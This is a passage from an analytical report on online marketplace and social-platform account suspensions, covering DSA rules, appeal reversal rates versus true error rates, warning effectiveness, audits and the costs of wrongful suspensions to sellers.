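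European law requires a simple form of graduated sanctions for users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Under Article 23 of the DSA, a platform must suspend them, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. It has to judge each case on the number of illegal items, their share of everything the user posted, the gravity of the misuse and, where possible, the user's intention. The share matters to large shops because 60 illegal listings out of 10,000 suggest a mistake, while 60 out of 70 suggest deliberate abuse.

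"Manifestly" narrows the rule considerably, because the illegality must be evident to a layperson without real analysis. A dispute over whether a reseller needs a brand's permission wouldn't qualify. Article 23 also doesn't cover suspensions under a platform's own terms, which are more common, so the counts that platforms must publish under it cover only a small part of the problem.

Article 23 also applies to accusers. After warning people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded notices, a platform must stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. A brand that kept filing baseless counterfeit claims against resellers could temporarily lose access to the complaints system. A similar rule would help the UK seller who suspected a rival of sabotage, if he could show a pattern of unfounded complaints.

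In June 2026, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ruled for the first time on a permanent ban. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that Meta was right to terminate the account. But it criticised Meta for having no penalty for such serious violations between permanently disabling an account and letting the strike system run its course. It thought a long suspension with an end date may be more proportionate where there are mitigating factors.

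Instagram had almost no penalties short of termination. Meta told the Oversight Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It only stops them from broadcasting live, a feature that is open to accounts with more than 1,000 followers and that many people never use. Meta had blocked the banned account from broadcasting live ten times, seven of them for 30 days, and the violations continued. This penalty fails the test above because it stops almost none of the harm, even though it does almost no harm to an honest user. The Board suggested a read-only mode, in which users can see posts but can't publish any.

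The same case also shows a risk of graduated sanctions. While the account collected penalties that didn't matter to its owner, the threats stayed up, and Meta acted on them only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board can't tell whether a read-only month would have changed his behaviour. It treated the case as a pilot and offered principles instead of formal recommendations. In the reply quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, Meta welcomed the decision and promised a response but did not commit to temporary suspensions.

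More than 750 people sent the Oversight Board comments that met its terms, and many said they didn't understand why they had lost their accounts. Vincenzo Roselli, whose comment appears on the Board's comments page, had run a Facebook page for more than ten years. He said Meta permanently suspended it after a trademark complaint in December 2025, then refused to restore it even though the complainant had formally withdrawn the claim. If Meta had removed only the disputed material until the two sides settled, the page would have stayed up.

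### Holding the money while people argue

YouTube handles copyright disputes about money differently. Its Content ID system compares uploaded videos with files supplied by film studios, record labels and other rightsholders. When a video matches, the rightsholder can block it or take its advertising revenue, and most choose the revenue.

If the creator disputes the claim and both sides want the video to earn money, the ads keep running. According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, the company keeps the revenue separate and pays it to whoever wins. This hold has a very small *H*, at least for a creator who can wait, because the video stays up and its audience keeps growing.

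However, YouTube holds all the revenue from the first day of the claim only if the creator disputes within five days. If she disputes on day ten, YouTube holds only what the video earns from then on, and the claimant gets the earlier money. A video about yesterday's football match may have earned most of its income by then. Even a creator who disputes promptly and wins can wait a while. In YouTube's example, a creator disputes a claim on 12 July and wins on 6 August, and her revenue data for those weeks appears between 10 and 20 September.

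In 2025, rightsholders made 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Creators disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. They also won 75% of the appeals they filed after a claimant rejected their dispute. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the rightsholder had to sue or give up, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

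The 67% of disputes that creators won may include some in which the copyright claim was valid, because nobody independent decides these disputes. The claimant gets the first review, and YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim expires if the claimant doesn't answer within 30 days. YouTube counts an expired claim as a win for the creator, even if the video infringed copyright.

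The low dispute rate is no better as a measure of accuracy. The EFF, a digital-rights group, reports that creators are afraid to dispute claims because they might lose their channels. The fear has some basis, since a claimant can answer a dispute with a formal removal request, which can lead to a copyright strike. A creator may therefore sensibly accept a mild penalty, such as losing $40 from one video, rather than put the whole channel at risk by disputing it.

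Content ID also deals with an easier problem than most marketplaces do. Rightsholders chose to earn money from more than 90% of claims in 2025, so both sides usually want the video to stay up and disagree only about who gets paid. Holding the revenue of a shop that sells overheating chargers wouldn't prevent a fire. Holding revenue would work much better against a shop that sells consoles it doesn't have, because customers could get refunds from the held money. But a hold is harder on an honest shop than on a creator, because the shop has to buy stock and postage for every sale, while the creator has already made the video.

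### Do warnings work?

Platforms report that most people who receive mild penalties do not break the rules again. Bickert reported that nearly 80% of Facebook users with few strikes did not break the rules again in the next 60 days. According to YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings*, more than 80% of creators who receive a warning never violate its policies again. In 2019, just before it introduced warnings, YouTube said that 94% of channels that received a first strike never received a second (Tubefilter, 2019).

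None of these figures has a comparison group, so they can't show what the penalty achieved. Most people rarely break the rules in any two-month period, and somebody caught once by bad luck will probably not be caught again soon, whatever the platform does. Taken at face value, the two YouTube figures would even suggest that warnings made creators behave worse, which is a good reason not to treat them as measures of the warnings' effect. The figures also don't separate out wrong flags, so an honest creator who receives a mistaken warning and never trips the filter again is counted in the 80% as somebody the warning reformed.

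*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) provides a comparison group, which these figures lack. Facebook's software scores comments and automatically deletes most of those above a threshold. Comments just above and just below it are nearly identical, so differences in what their authors do next are probably due to the deletion. US users with no earlier deletions received a warning along with the deletion, and Facebook acted against 0.12 fewer comments per person among them in the following week. Users just below the threshold averaged 0.23, so the deletion and warning roughly halved later violations. The effect on violations persisted after 28 days.

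The 0.23 average also helps in interpreting the platforms' figures. Users just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations, so at least 77% of them had none that week, even though their comments hadn't scored high enough for automatic deletion. A week is much shorter than Bickert's 60 days, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but a large majority of users can avoid violations without the platform correcting them.

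Part of the improvement came from people commenting less. In the first week, users whose comments Facebook deleted posted about 4.6 fewer comments than the average of 13 among users just below the threshold. The effect faded within a month, but somebody who posts for a living would lose income by posting less for that long.

Repeat offenders also lost the right to post for 24 hours, and their later violations fell about as much as first offenders' did. The two groups are different people, so this doesn't prove that the suspension had no added effect. Hiding a comment instead of deleting it had no measurable effect on its author. Perhaps hiding would work at a different threshold, as *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* suggests, or perhaps people don't learn much from a penalty they may not notice.

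Warnings alone seem to be weaker. For *Short of Suspension* (2021), researchers warned Twitter users that hateful language could get them suspended. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021), politely worded warnings reduced hateful language by 15 to 20%, but the effect had worn off a month later. The researchers had no power to suspend anybody, so the effect of a platform's own warning might last longer.

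Meta now lets people erase a first strike by completing a short course. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) reports that more than 2.1 million Facebook users did so between January and April 2025. In *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies*, Meta claims that people who erased a strike became less likely to break the same rule again, but does not say by how much. People who choose to take a course are probably already more willing than average to follow the rules.

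Meta also asked those users what had happened. Nearly half of the Facebook users who answered said they hadn't known the rule, but over 35% said Meta had misunderstood their post. The notice lets users either appeal or take a course to remove the warning. For an innocent person, the course may well be quicker, and it clears her record. But Meta then doesn't get the correction that a successful appeal would have provided, and it may flag the next person for the same harmless joke.

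All of this evidence is about moderating speech. Somebody who insults a stranger in a temper can be persuaded not to do it again. A seller with 500 fake handbags in stock has a stronger reason to continue, and a seller flagged for using the word "Brother" on birthday cards has done nothing that needs correcting.

### Free first offences

If every account gets a warning before any penalty, a ring with 50 accounts can offend 50 times and receive only warnings. Each new identity gives the ring another warning. The policy would also raise the value of Amazon accounts sold by brokers, who pay people for the use of their names.

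Meta's warning screen shows how quickly this can happen. A month after the successful test, Wilson and colleagues saw some abusive accounts resume scraping almost immediately after the warning appeared. The system went from choosing the warning 13% of the time to 4% as it learned that other responses worked better, and overall scraping continued to decline. A platform with a fixed sequence of sanctions would have kept showing the scrapers a screen they had learned to get past.

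A platform could make graduated sanctions harder to exploit by capping sales and delaying payouts for every new shop, so that a seller gains little from an unpunished first offence. It could reserve the gentler treatment for sellers with years of delivered orders. Honest beginners would grow more slowly, but they would know the limits in advance, and the platform would not be accusing them of anything.

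Another option is to link accounts held by the same person. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), an interview study of people who work in moderation, one participant contrasted first offenders with somebody on "the seventh account that they've created". The study argues that platforms are justified in using harsher measures, such as banning the device, when people have had chances to change and keep offending. That is fair if the seven accounts belong to one person. But a device ban also affects anyone else who uses the device, so this rule would not protect the woman who lost her shop over her husband's account.

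For everybody else, the moderation workers more modestly proposed giving users about 24 hours to undo the problem before any strike counted. This would suit a missing refund policy or a flagged word on a card, because the seller could fix or dispute it while the shop stayed open, but it would work very badly for the consoles.

Harsh temporary penalties can also help bad actors. Bickert wrote that Facebook's 30-day blocks sometimes let them stay on the site longer because the blocks made patterns of violations harder to spot, though Meta published no numbers for this. A persistent offender who is blocked from posting for a month doesn't collect the strikes that would get him removed.

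### Cheap penalties for more people

A platform that can impose a mild penalty will use it on people it would otherwise have left alone. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, a platform with two options should act only above 0.80, while one with three should act above 0.19. If 100 accounts are at 0.40, the two-option platform leaves them all open, at a total cost of $400,000. The three-option platform holds them all, which reduces the total to $180,000. But 60 honest sellers who would have lost nothing each lose $2,000, mainly for the benefit of buyers.

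A wrong suspension costs about 20 times as much as a wrong hold, so a platform that wrongly held more than 20 sellers for each wrong suspension it avoided would do honest sellers more harm than before. That could easily happen, because the platform bears little of a hold's cost. If holding an honest shop's payouts costs the platform $20 in fees, and holding a fraudster's cuts its loss from $4,500 to $675, then a platform counting only its own money should hold any account with more than about a 0.5% chance of being bad. In the first section's example, 1% of all accounts were bad, so the platform would save money by holding the payouts of even a shop it had no reason to suspect.

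A graduated system needs limits on its milder steps, perhaps more than on termination, because people at least notice a termination. A hold could end automatically after a fixed number of days unless the platform has found evidence of a violation, and the platform could pay interest on the held money or compensate sellers it clears. Having to pay each honest seller the full $2,000 would give the platform a reason to check quickly and to leave the 0.5% cases alone.

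### When wrong flags add up

Strike systems protect people well against random errors. Suppose a creator posts 100 videos in 90 days and the software has a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each one. Four wrong flags would give her YouTube's warning and all three strikes. If the errors are independent and she never appeals, the chance of four or more is about 0.17% (ignoring the weeks when she can't post).

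Suppose instead that she makes videos about kitchen knives, and the software wrongly flags 5% of them because it mistakes the knives for weapons. That error rate is ten times higher, and it raises the chance of four or more wrong flags to about 74%. Graduated sanctions protect the average creator from bad luck, but they do very little for her or for a seller like Azeeda.

Graduated sanctions can even make matters worse. By the last step, the creator has had a warning and two temporary bans and appears to have ignored them all. A reviewer who sees that history may give her less benefit of the doubt than they would give a first offender.

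Platforms could fix much of this fairly cheaply. They could count flags with the same cause as one until a person has checked at least one of them, and drop any flag that a seller successfully disputes. Letting old strikes expire also helps, as YouTube does after 90 days and Meta after a year. Sellers also need to know how many strikes lead to a penalty. The Oversight Board found that Meta's own pages gave both five and ten as the number that could lead to a 30-day restriction.

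### Open shops that nobody can find

A penalty can also be harsher than it sounds. Amazon's product pages normally have a panel, known as the Buy Box, with the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons, and 98% of the site's sales go through it. Amazon sometimes removes the panel because it decides that no offer for the product deserves it. The product stays on sale, but shoppers have to click through to a separate page of offers. *Determinants and Effects of Buy Box Suppression on Amazon* (Gleason, Zhang and Wilson, 2026) tracked 17,754 products every hour for eight weeks in 2024 to study why Amazon removes the panel and what effects the removal has.

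Products that lost the panel dropped about 18 percentage points in the search results within an hour, measured as a share of the page, compared with similar products that kept it. After two days the drop was 29 points. The affected products disappeared from search advertisements within 12 hours, and their sales rank was 12% worse after 48 hours.

A 12% worse sales rank doesn't mean 12% fewer sales, and two days of it probably wouldn't ruin anybody. Half of these episodes were over in six hours, but a few lasted far longer, which raised the average to 48 hours, and 168 of the products had no Buy Box at any point in the eight weeks. Gleason and colleagues based their estimates only on cases where the previously featured offer had left the market, and after matching they had 644 that lasted at least two days. They couldn't see returns or stock levels, which might explain some of the difference.

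Most of the sellers had done nothing wrong. The most likely trigger for hiding the panel was that the featured seller dropped out and no other seller's offer was as good. A large price rise by the featured seller was the next most important trigger, and a lower price at a rival such as Walmart had a smaller effect. This mostly supports Amazon's explanation that it hides the panel when it has no good offer to put there, although the US government has accused the company of hiding it to punish sellers for charging less elsewhere. Losing the panel also affects every seller of the product, including one who has kept her price the same for a year.

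The study shows how much a platform can hurt a shop without suspending it. If lower visibility costs an honest seller $30,000 and a suspension would cost $40,500, lowering visibility is worth using only if it stops more than about three-quarters of a bad actor's harm. It could do that when the shop depends on search traffic, but not when the shop sends buyers its own links.

Lower visibility is also the penalty that sellers and creators are least likely to detect. *Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann, 2026) criticises the lack of transparency and redress in shadow banning, in which a platform deliberately shows a person's posts to fewer people. A creator whose views fall by half may blame the season, the thumbnail or herself. She can't appeal against a decision she doesn't know about, so it will never be counted in a platform's reversal rate.

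## How often suspensions are wrong

All four positions depend partly on what share of suspended sellers are honest. Suspending on suspicion is fairly easy to defend if one in a hundred is honest, but much harder if one in three is, as in the invented example in the first section. Most published figures instead measure the share of appeals that succeed.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

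In two years, people in the EU used the DSA's complaints process to challenge 165 million decisions, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These figures cover decisions about both content and accounts, so a deleted comment counts as much as a closed shop. The Commission also reported that in the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms and did not concern content reported as illegal, so a reversal usually means that a platform changed its decision about how its own rules applied.

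Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect figures on complaints in a standard format. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the very large platforms' filings for the second half of 2025. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they decided, or 39.1%. Google Search logged another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes.

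| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |

Amazon and SHEIN together received only about 2% of the complaints behind the 39.1% average, so it mostly reflects social media. The two companies' own rates are much higher and look alarming at first.

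SHEIN reversed more than nine in ten contested decisions, but it was probably wrong less often than that. Many of the reversals likely came after sellers supplied paperwork. According to Amazon's *EU DSA Risk Assessment Report* (2025), a seller can either dispute a decision or fix the violation and then appeal. Suppose Amazon removes a toy because the seller has no safety certificate, and she gets one a week later. Amazon restores the listing, but its original decision was correct under its rule. Another seller may have had the certificate all along, but nobody asked her for it. Both cases count as reversals, though only the second seller did nothing wrong.

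Amazon's reversal rate has also changed too much to be a plausible measure of its accuracy. In the second half of 2023, Amazon received 131,821 complaints in the EU and reversed 36,408 decisions, or about 28%, according to its *EU Store Transparency Report* (2024). Two years later the rate was 67.1%, on more than three times as many complaints. Amazon's decisions may have got worse, or sellers may have learned which documents work. Amazon may also be counting different things, because the standard format was introduced between the two reports.

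Two other Amazon figures make a change in counting more likely, because offending probably didn't rise tenfold in two years. In the second half of 2023, Amazon took action against 39,415 users for publishing illegal content. In the same months of 2025, it reported 384,805 suspensions for repeatedly publishing manifestly illegal content, a narrower offence.

Very large platforms must report every six months. Most of them, including Amazon and YouTube's owner Google, published newer reports in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, so the percentages above may have changed again.

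### Accounts and listings

A seller who loses one listing is in a very different position from one who loses the whole account, but the complaint figures combine the two. On Amazon, listings dominate. It took about 280 million actions on its own initiative in the EU in the second half of 2023. Around 251 million of them removed or disabled content, and only 0.7 million suspended an account, which is one action in 400. (Amazon listed another 0.7 million separately as total suspensions of a service, and 0.3 million as suspended payments.)

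At most about 5% of the 0.7 million suspended accounts were restored through complaints, assuming that every one of Amazon's 36,408 reversals restored an account. The real share was almost certainly lower, because some of the reversals must have been about listings. But this doesn't show that Amazon was right to suspend the rest. Some of those accounts belonged to bad actors who didn't bother to complain, and some may have belonged to honest sellers who gave up.

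On Facebook and Instagram, by contrast, most recorded actions are against accounts. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of eight social platforms with the entries they had sent to the EU's public database of moderation decisions. More than 75% of Meta's entries concerned accounts.

Facebook alone accounted for about 138 million entries in six months, when it had about 262 million monthly users in the EU. Facebook can't have suspended half its real users, so most of these accounts were presumably fake, unless many entries were about the same accounts. A few thousand small businesses losing their pages by mistake would not visibly change a total that large.

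Actions against accounts are also hard to find in the database. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), it has no dedicated field for marking them, so platforms have to file them under "other" and explain them in free text.

Even the total number of actions is uncertain. In its half-yearly report, YouTube said it took about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content under its terms, but it entered only about 170,000 in the database. X reported 20.9 million such actions and entered none. An error rate calculated by dividing YouTube's reversals by its actions would be more than 170 times higher using the database total than using the report's total. Trujillo and colleagues couldn't tell which source was more accurate, because both come from the platforms.

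### What platforms report about their own precision

The standard reports also include the precision of automated moderation, meaning the share of the software's flags that were correct. This is much closer to what a suspended seller would want to know. If reversal rates were a good guide to errors, the platforms with the lowest precision should reverse the most complaints. For the three platforms that appear in both sets of figures above, the order is the opposite:

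| Platform | Automated flags that were wrong | Complaints reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2.4% | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 6% | 11.8% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 13.7% | 9.6% |

TikTok ranks worst of the three platforms by reversal rate but best by precision. Three platforms are too few to prove that the two measures are unrelated, and the precision figures cover only automated decisions, while people can also complain about decisions made by humans.

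The platforms calculate precision themselves, and some of their figures are inconsistent. Snapchat reported a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.95 (the share of violations that the software caught) and an accuracy of 0.84 (the share of its decisions that were right). With that precision and recall, accuracy would have to be at least about 0.89. The three figures must come from different samples or be averages of some kind.

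Accuracy is the least useful of the three measures. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for users' content, although its software caught only 0.15% of violations. Both figures can be true if about 1% of the content broke the rules, because software that flags almost nothing will be right about the other 99%. A marketplace with few fraudsters could report similar accuracy even if most of the sellers it suspended were honest.

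In the second half of 2023, Amazon took 33 million fully automated actions in the EU, and it reported that 93% of its fully automated decisions were accurate. If that rate covers only the actions it took, and not its decisions not to act, about 2.3 million of those actions were wrong. Amazon reversed 36,408 decisions of all kinds after complaints, so even if every reversal corrected an automated error, the reversals corrected fewer than 2% of those errors.

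Most of those 2.3 million errors probably involved listings, and Amazon may have corrected some without receiving a complaint. But the comparison shows that reversals can make errors look either more or less common than they are. The 28% reversal rate was four times the 7% error rate that Amazon gave for its software, while the number of reversals was a tiny fraction of the number of errors.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

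People who appeal are not a random sample of the people a platform suspends. In an invented example, a platform suspends 10,000 accounts, 1,500 of them wrongly. Of the wrongly suspended users, 40% appeal, as do 10% of those correctly suspended. The platform's reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong suspensions that are appealed and 10% of the correct ones.

That makes 600 appeals from honest sellers and 850 from bad actors. The reviewers reinstate 480 honest sellers and 85 bad actors, so they reverse 565 of the 1,450 suspensions appealed, or 39%. That is almost the same as the European average, but only 15% of all the suspensions were wrong, and 1,020 honest sellers are still suspended.

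In general, let *w* be the share of suspensions that are wrong. Let *a* be the share of wrongly suspended sellers who appeal and *r* the share of their appeals that succeed, and let *a′* and *r′* be the same shares for bad actors. Then

reversal rate = (*war* + (1 − *w*)*a′r′*) / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)*a′*)

The platform publishes the left-hand side. An outsider who wants *w* would need to know all four of the other numbers, and the European reports give none of them. Very different platforms can therefore have the same reversal rate. Here are three, with equally good reviewers:

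| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions, out of 10,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Honest sellers who appeal | 400 (80%) | 600 (40%) | 400 (10%) |
| Bad actors who appeal | 570 (6%) | 850 (10%) | 570 (9.5%) |
| Reversal rate | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Honest sellers still suspended | 180 | 1,020 | 3,680 |

Platform B is the one from the example. Platform C might be a site with an appeals process so confusing that most honest users give up. Platform C is wrong eight times as often as Platform A, but nobody could distinguish the two by their reversal rates.

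Honest sellers may be more or less likely to appeal than fraudulent ones. An honest seller with years of reviews has a lot to recover, but an honest beginner may not understand the accusation, and a fraud ring can easily send the same polished appeal for all 50 of its accounts.

A platform can also lower its reversal rate by reviewing appeals less carefully. If the reviewers in the example reversed only 40% of the wrong suspensions that reached them, the rate would fall from 39% to 22%, and another 240 honest sellers would stay suspended. A regulator who praised platforms for low reversal rates would be encouraging them to leave wrong suspensions in place.

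YouTube's 9.6% could therefore mean that its decisions are good, that its reviewers are strict or that many of the complaints it receives have no merit. There is some evidence for the last explanation. In the same six months, YouTube reported 1,516,915 penalties for manifestly unfounded complaints, nearly all of the 1,654,304 that Maynard found across the platforms. Under Article 23 of the DSA, the platform temporarily stops processing a penalized person's complaints. But YouTube also decides which complaints are unfounded, and creators who fear the penalty may not complain about less serious decisions.

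The rate of successful appeals also depends on which appeals are counted. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, reported that it approved 3,488 user appeals, or 42% of those it received. The appeals it received included 865 duplicates of earlier ones, and leaving those out would raise the rate to 47%.

Dividing reversals by all suspensions, instead of by appeals, usually gives a figure that is too low, because this assumes that everyone who didn't appeal was guilty. In the example it would give 565 out of 10,000, or about 6%, when the true rate is 15%. It would still be useful to have both figures, since a 39% reversal rate means something very different if one suspended seller in seven appeals than if one in 500 does.

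### Advertisers and merchants

Few companies publish anything about business accounts alone, but Google's *We’ve significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions* reports that the company cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by over 80% through clearer policies, new uses of AI in detection and better reviews.

Google gave no starting rate for the 80% cut, which could take the share of wrong suspensions from 50% to about 10%, or from 1% to 0.2%. It also didn't explain what it counts as incorrect. The announcement describes two groups of legitimate advertisers who lose their accounts, those Google misjudged and those who broke a policy unintentionally. Clearer policies would mostly help the second group, whose suspensions are not wrong in the sense used here.

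If Google learns of its mistakes mainly through appeals, the number could also have fallen because fewer honest advertisers appealed or because fewer of them won. Google said it had made appeals more effective at the same time, which should have brought more mistakes to light, so a real improvement is more likely. But a drop of this size suggests that Google had been making many avoidable mistakes, though only Google knows how many.

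The P2B Regulation has produced even less information about errors. Shopify's *Legal Notices* report that merchants made eight complaints through its P2B form in 2025, mostly about payouts and two-factor authentication, and that Shopify overturned one decision. With so few cases, the 12.5% reversal rate is almost meaningless. If the eight were a random sample, the true rate could be anything from under 1% to about 53%. If only eight merchants used the form in a year, nearly everyone with a problem must have taken it elsewhere.

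Amazon's *Rapport 2024 relatif aux vendeurs partenaires européens* shows that complaints made up 7.1% of the contacts Amazon received from sellers in the EU in 2024. The rest presumably include questions about deliveries and tax forms. If thousands of sellers wrote to ask about a new warehouse, the percentage would fall even if Amazon treated sellers no differently.

### Reporting business accounts separately

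Platforms could fix some of these problems without new research. They know which accounts earn money because they pay or charge the owners. A useful report would show how many of these accounts the platform suspended, how many owners appealed and how many got an answer. It would list suspensions made on suspicion separately from those that followed a full investigation.

It would also separate reversals where the seller hadn't broken the rule from those where she had since fixed the problem. The reviewer already has to know this to decide the appeal, so recording it would take only a few seconds. The split might show that SHEIN's 93.5% consists mostly of sellers who later supplied missing certificates, or mostly of sellers who were wrongly suspended.

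The EU also lets approved researchers ask platforms for internal data. Amazon offers them the number of complaints by country and date, the grounds for them, and how many led to a reversal. Researchers could use this data to check whether complaints jumped after Amazon introduced a new filter, but not whether the filter's decisions were correct.

### Checking a random sample

A platform could most directly find the share of suspensions that are wrong by checking a random sample, which it also needs for setting its threshold. Checking 1,000 suspensions would give a fairly good estimate. At the $300 per check assumed earlier, this would cost $300,000, which a large marketplace could easily afford.

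The reviewers shouldn't know what the platform decided. If they know an account was suspended, they may look for reasons to agree, especially if a colleague made the decision. The platform could mix in accounts it hadn't suspended and hide the outcome of each case. Reviewing those accounts would also help it estimate how many bad actors it was missing.

Reviewers make mistakes too, but it is possible to correct for them. Suppose they clear 80% of the honest sellers they look at and 10% of the bad actors, as in the appeals example. If 150 of the 1,000 suspensions were wrong, the reviewers would clear 120 honest sellers and 85 bad actors, and the audit would seem to show an error share of 20.5%. The correct share is

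(0.205 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.15

A sample of this size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The platform could measure how often the reviewers were wrong by mixing in some cases with known answers, such as a shop that had sold fakes to a test buyer, or a reseller whose invoices the brand had confirmed.

A single average could still hide the worst failures. Amazon says it tests the precision of each new control before using it, and gives the example of a model that removes listings containing a trademarked term, the kind of filter Azeeda described. If such a filter flagged 100,000 listings and its only errors were 1,000 greeting cards, its precision would be 99%, and it would pass almost any test. But 60 of those cards could belong to one seller, who would lose her account. An audit should therefore count accounts as well as listings, and sample each rule separately.

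The DSA requires yearly audits of the largest platforms, and the auditors already take random samples. KPMG audited Amazon's EU store for the year to June 2025 and tested 88 requirements. Its overall opinion was negative, as EU rules require when a platform fails even one requirement. In one sample, more than 5% of the explanations Amazon sent to users left out whether software had helped make the decision.

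That test checked whether Amazon had given people the required information, not whether its accusations were true. KPMG also gave no opinion on Amazon's algorithms beyond the parts relevant to its legal duties. The EU could use the same samples to check whether each seller had done what the explanation described.

An auditor would need the platform's evidence to tell whether a suspension was wrong, but outside reviewers often can't get it. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, reported in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content in the vast majority of suspension cases. An audit that had to skip those cases might miss the weakest suspensions, because platforms have the most reason to withhold evidence when it is poor.

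### Leaving some accounts open

A review of the file can show whether a seller had already broken a rule, but it helps much less when the platform acted on a prediction. For example, if the platform suspends the console shop on its second day, nobody will learn whether the consoles existed.

If a platform trains its next model on the assumption that every suspended account was a bad actor, the new model will learn to repeat the old one's mistakes. It will still score well in tests, because the test cases have the same wrong labels.

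A platform can estimate how often its suspensions are wrong by leaving a small random group of flagged accounts open and seeing what they do. In the example from the first section, the system flags 13,950 accounts, of which about 65% are bad. A 1% sample would be about 140 accounts, roughly 90 of them bad and 50 honest. If each bad account did the full $10,000 in harm, the experiment would cost $900,000.

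The platform could reduce that a great deal by delaying payouts while it watched. With the earlier figures for a ten-day hold, the 90 fraudsters would do $135,000 of harm and the 50 honest sellers would lose a total of $100,000. Suspending those 50 would have cost about $2 million, so in this example the experiment is much cheaper than the suspensions it replaces. The platform should also refund any buyers who lost money, since they didn't agree to take part.

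A sample of 140 would give the share of honest accounts to within about eight percentage points. That is rough, but enough to distinguish a system that is wrong about a third of the time from one that is wrong about a twentieth of the time. The platform could repeat the experiment every few months and combine the results.

Meta's scraping experiment covered about 1.1 million suspect accounts, which shows that random tests on such accounts are practical. Some accounts should never be included, such as a shop selling chargers that may catch fire. The results would be wrong if fraudsters knew how long the test lasted, because they could ship real goods until it ended and then start cheating. The platform would have to vary the test's length, keep it secret, and continue watching the accounts that had behaved well.

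## What a wrong suspension costs, and what a missed bad actor costs

In the marketplace example, the platform had to be about 80% sure before it suspended anyone, because a wrong suspension cost an honest seller $40,000 and a missed bad actor cost everybody a combined $10,000. Both amounts were guesses. There is little research on the actual costs, and most of it covers small or unusual groups, but it helps show which guesses are reasonable.

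### The parts of a seller's loss

A suspended shop's income stops at once, while many of its bills keep coming. The platform charges storage fees for stock in its warehouse, and Rep. Balint's office says some sellers have paid these fees for months while Amazon did nothing about its own mistake. A seller who borrowed to buy that stock still has to repay the loan, and her staff still expect their wages. She may hire a consultant or a lawyer to write her appeals. If she gets the account back, her products will probably have dropped in the search results, and some of the stock may be out of season.

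Sellers often describe the damage as lost sales, which overstates it. Amazon reports that independent sellers in the US averaged more than $375,000 in sales in 2025, or just over $31,000 a month. Suppose a shop takes $30,000 a month. Goods, postage and Amazon's fees cost $22,500, and the remaining $7,500 pays an assistant ($3,000), loan interest ($500) and the owner ($4,000). Amazon wrongly suspends the shop for three months, and its sales then climb steadily back to normal over the next three.

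| Part of the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Three months without the $7,500 | $22,500 |
| Slower sales during the recovery | $11,250 |
| Stock that went out of season | $5,000 |
| Consultant's fee | $2,000 |
| Storage fees | $900 |
| Total | $41,650 |

The total is close to the $40,000 guess, although the shop lost $135,000 in sales. Wages and loan interest aren't listed separately because the owner would have paid them from the missing $7,500 a month, so listing them would count the same money twice. If the owner lays off the assistant, the assistant bears part of the loss.

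Most sellers are probably much smaller than the shop in the table. Marketplace Pulse, a research firm, estimates that fewer than 8,000 sellers make half of Amazon's US sales, according to Modern Retail (2026), though Amazon disputes the figure. A shop a tenth the size would lose about $6,000, and the consultant's fee would be a third of that. In *Legal action advice needed*, an anonymous seller who had put savings into a new shop reported losing nearly $10,000 since Amazon suspended it. The seller didn't specify whether that was sales or profit.

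Termination costs more, because the owner loses a business she could have sold. During the pandemic, investment firms known as aggregators raised large sums to buy Amazon shops. If one of them would have paid two and a half years' profit for the shop in the table, termination costs the owner about $120,000. With that figure in the cost formula, the platform should be about 92% sure before it terminates the account.

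### Interviews with sellers

*Amazon's Trickle-Down Monopoly* (Weigel, 2023), published by the research institute Data & Society, is the most detailed research on Amazon sellers. The study drew on more than a year of interviews with 40 current and former merchants, according to Semafor's *How Amazon turned small businesses into day traders*.

Weigel told Hendrix (2023), in *The People Powering Amazon's Trickle Down Monopoly*, that she first tried to contact sellers at random from a list of 5,000 or 10,000, but that failed completely. She then got to know a few well-connected sellers and asked each person she interviewed to introduce her to others. This is a sensible way to reach people in a secretive trade, but it can't show how common anything is. People with a dramatic story may be more willing to talk, and sellers who do most of their business elsewhere are less likely to know the people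 making the introductions.

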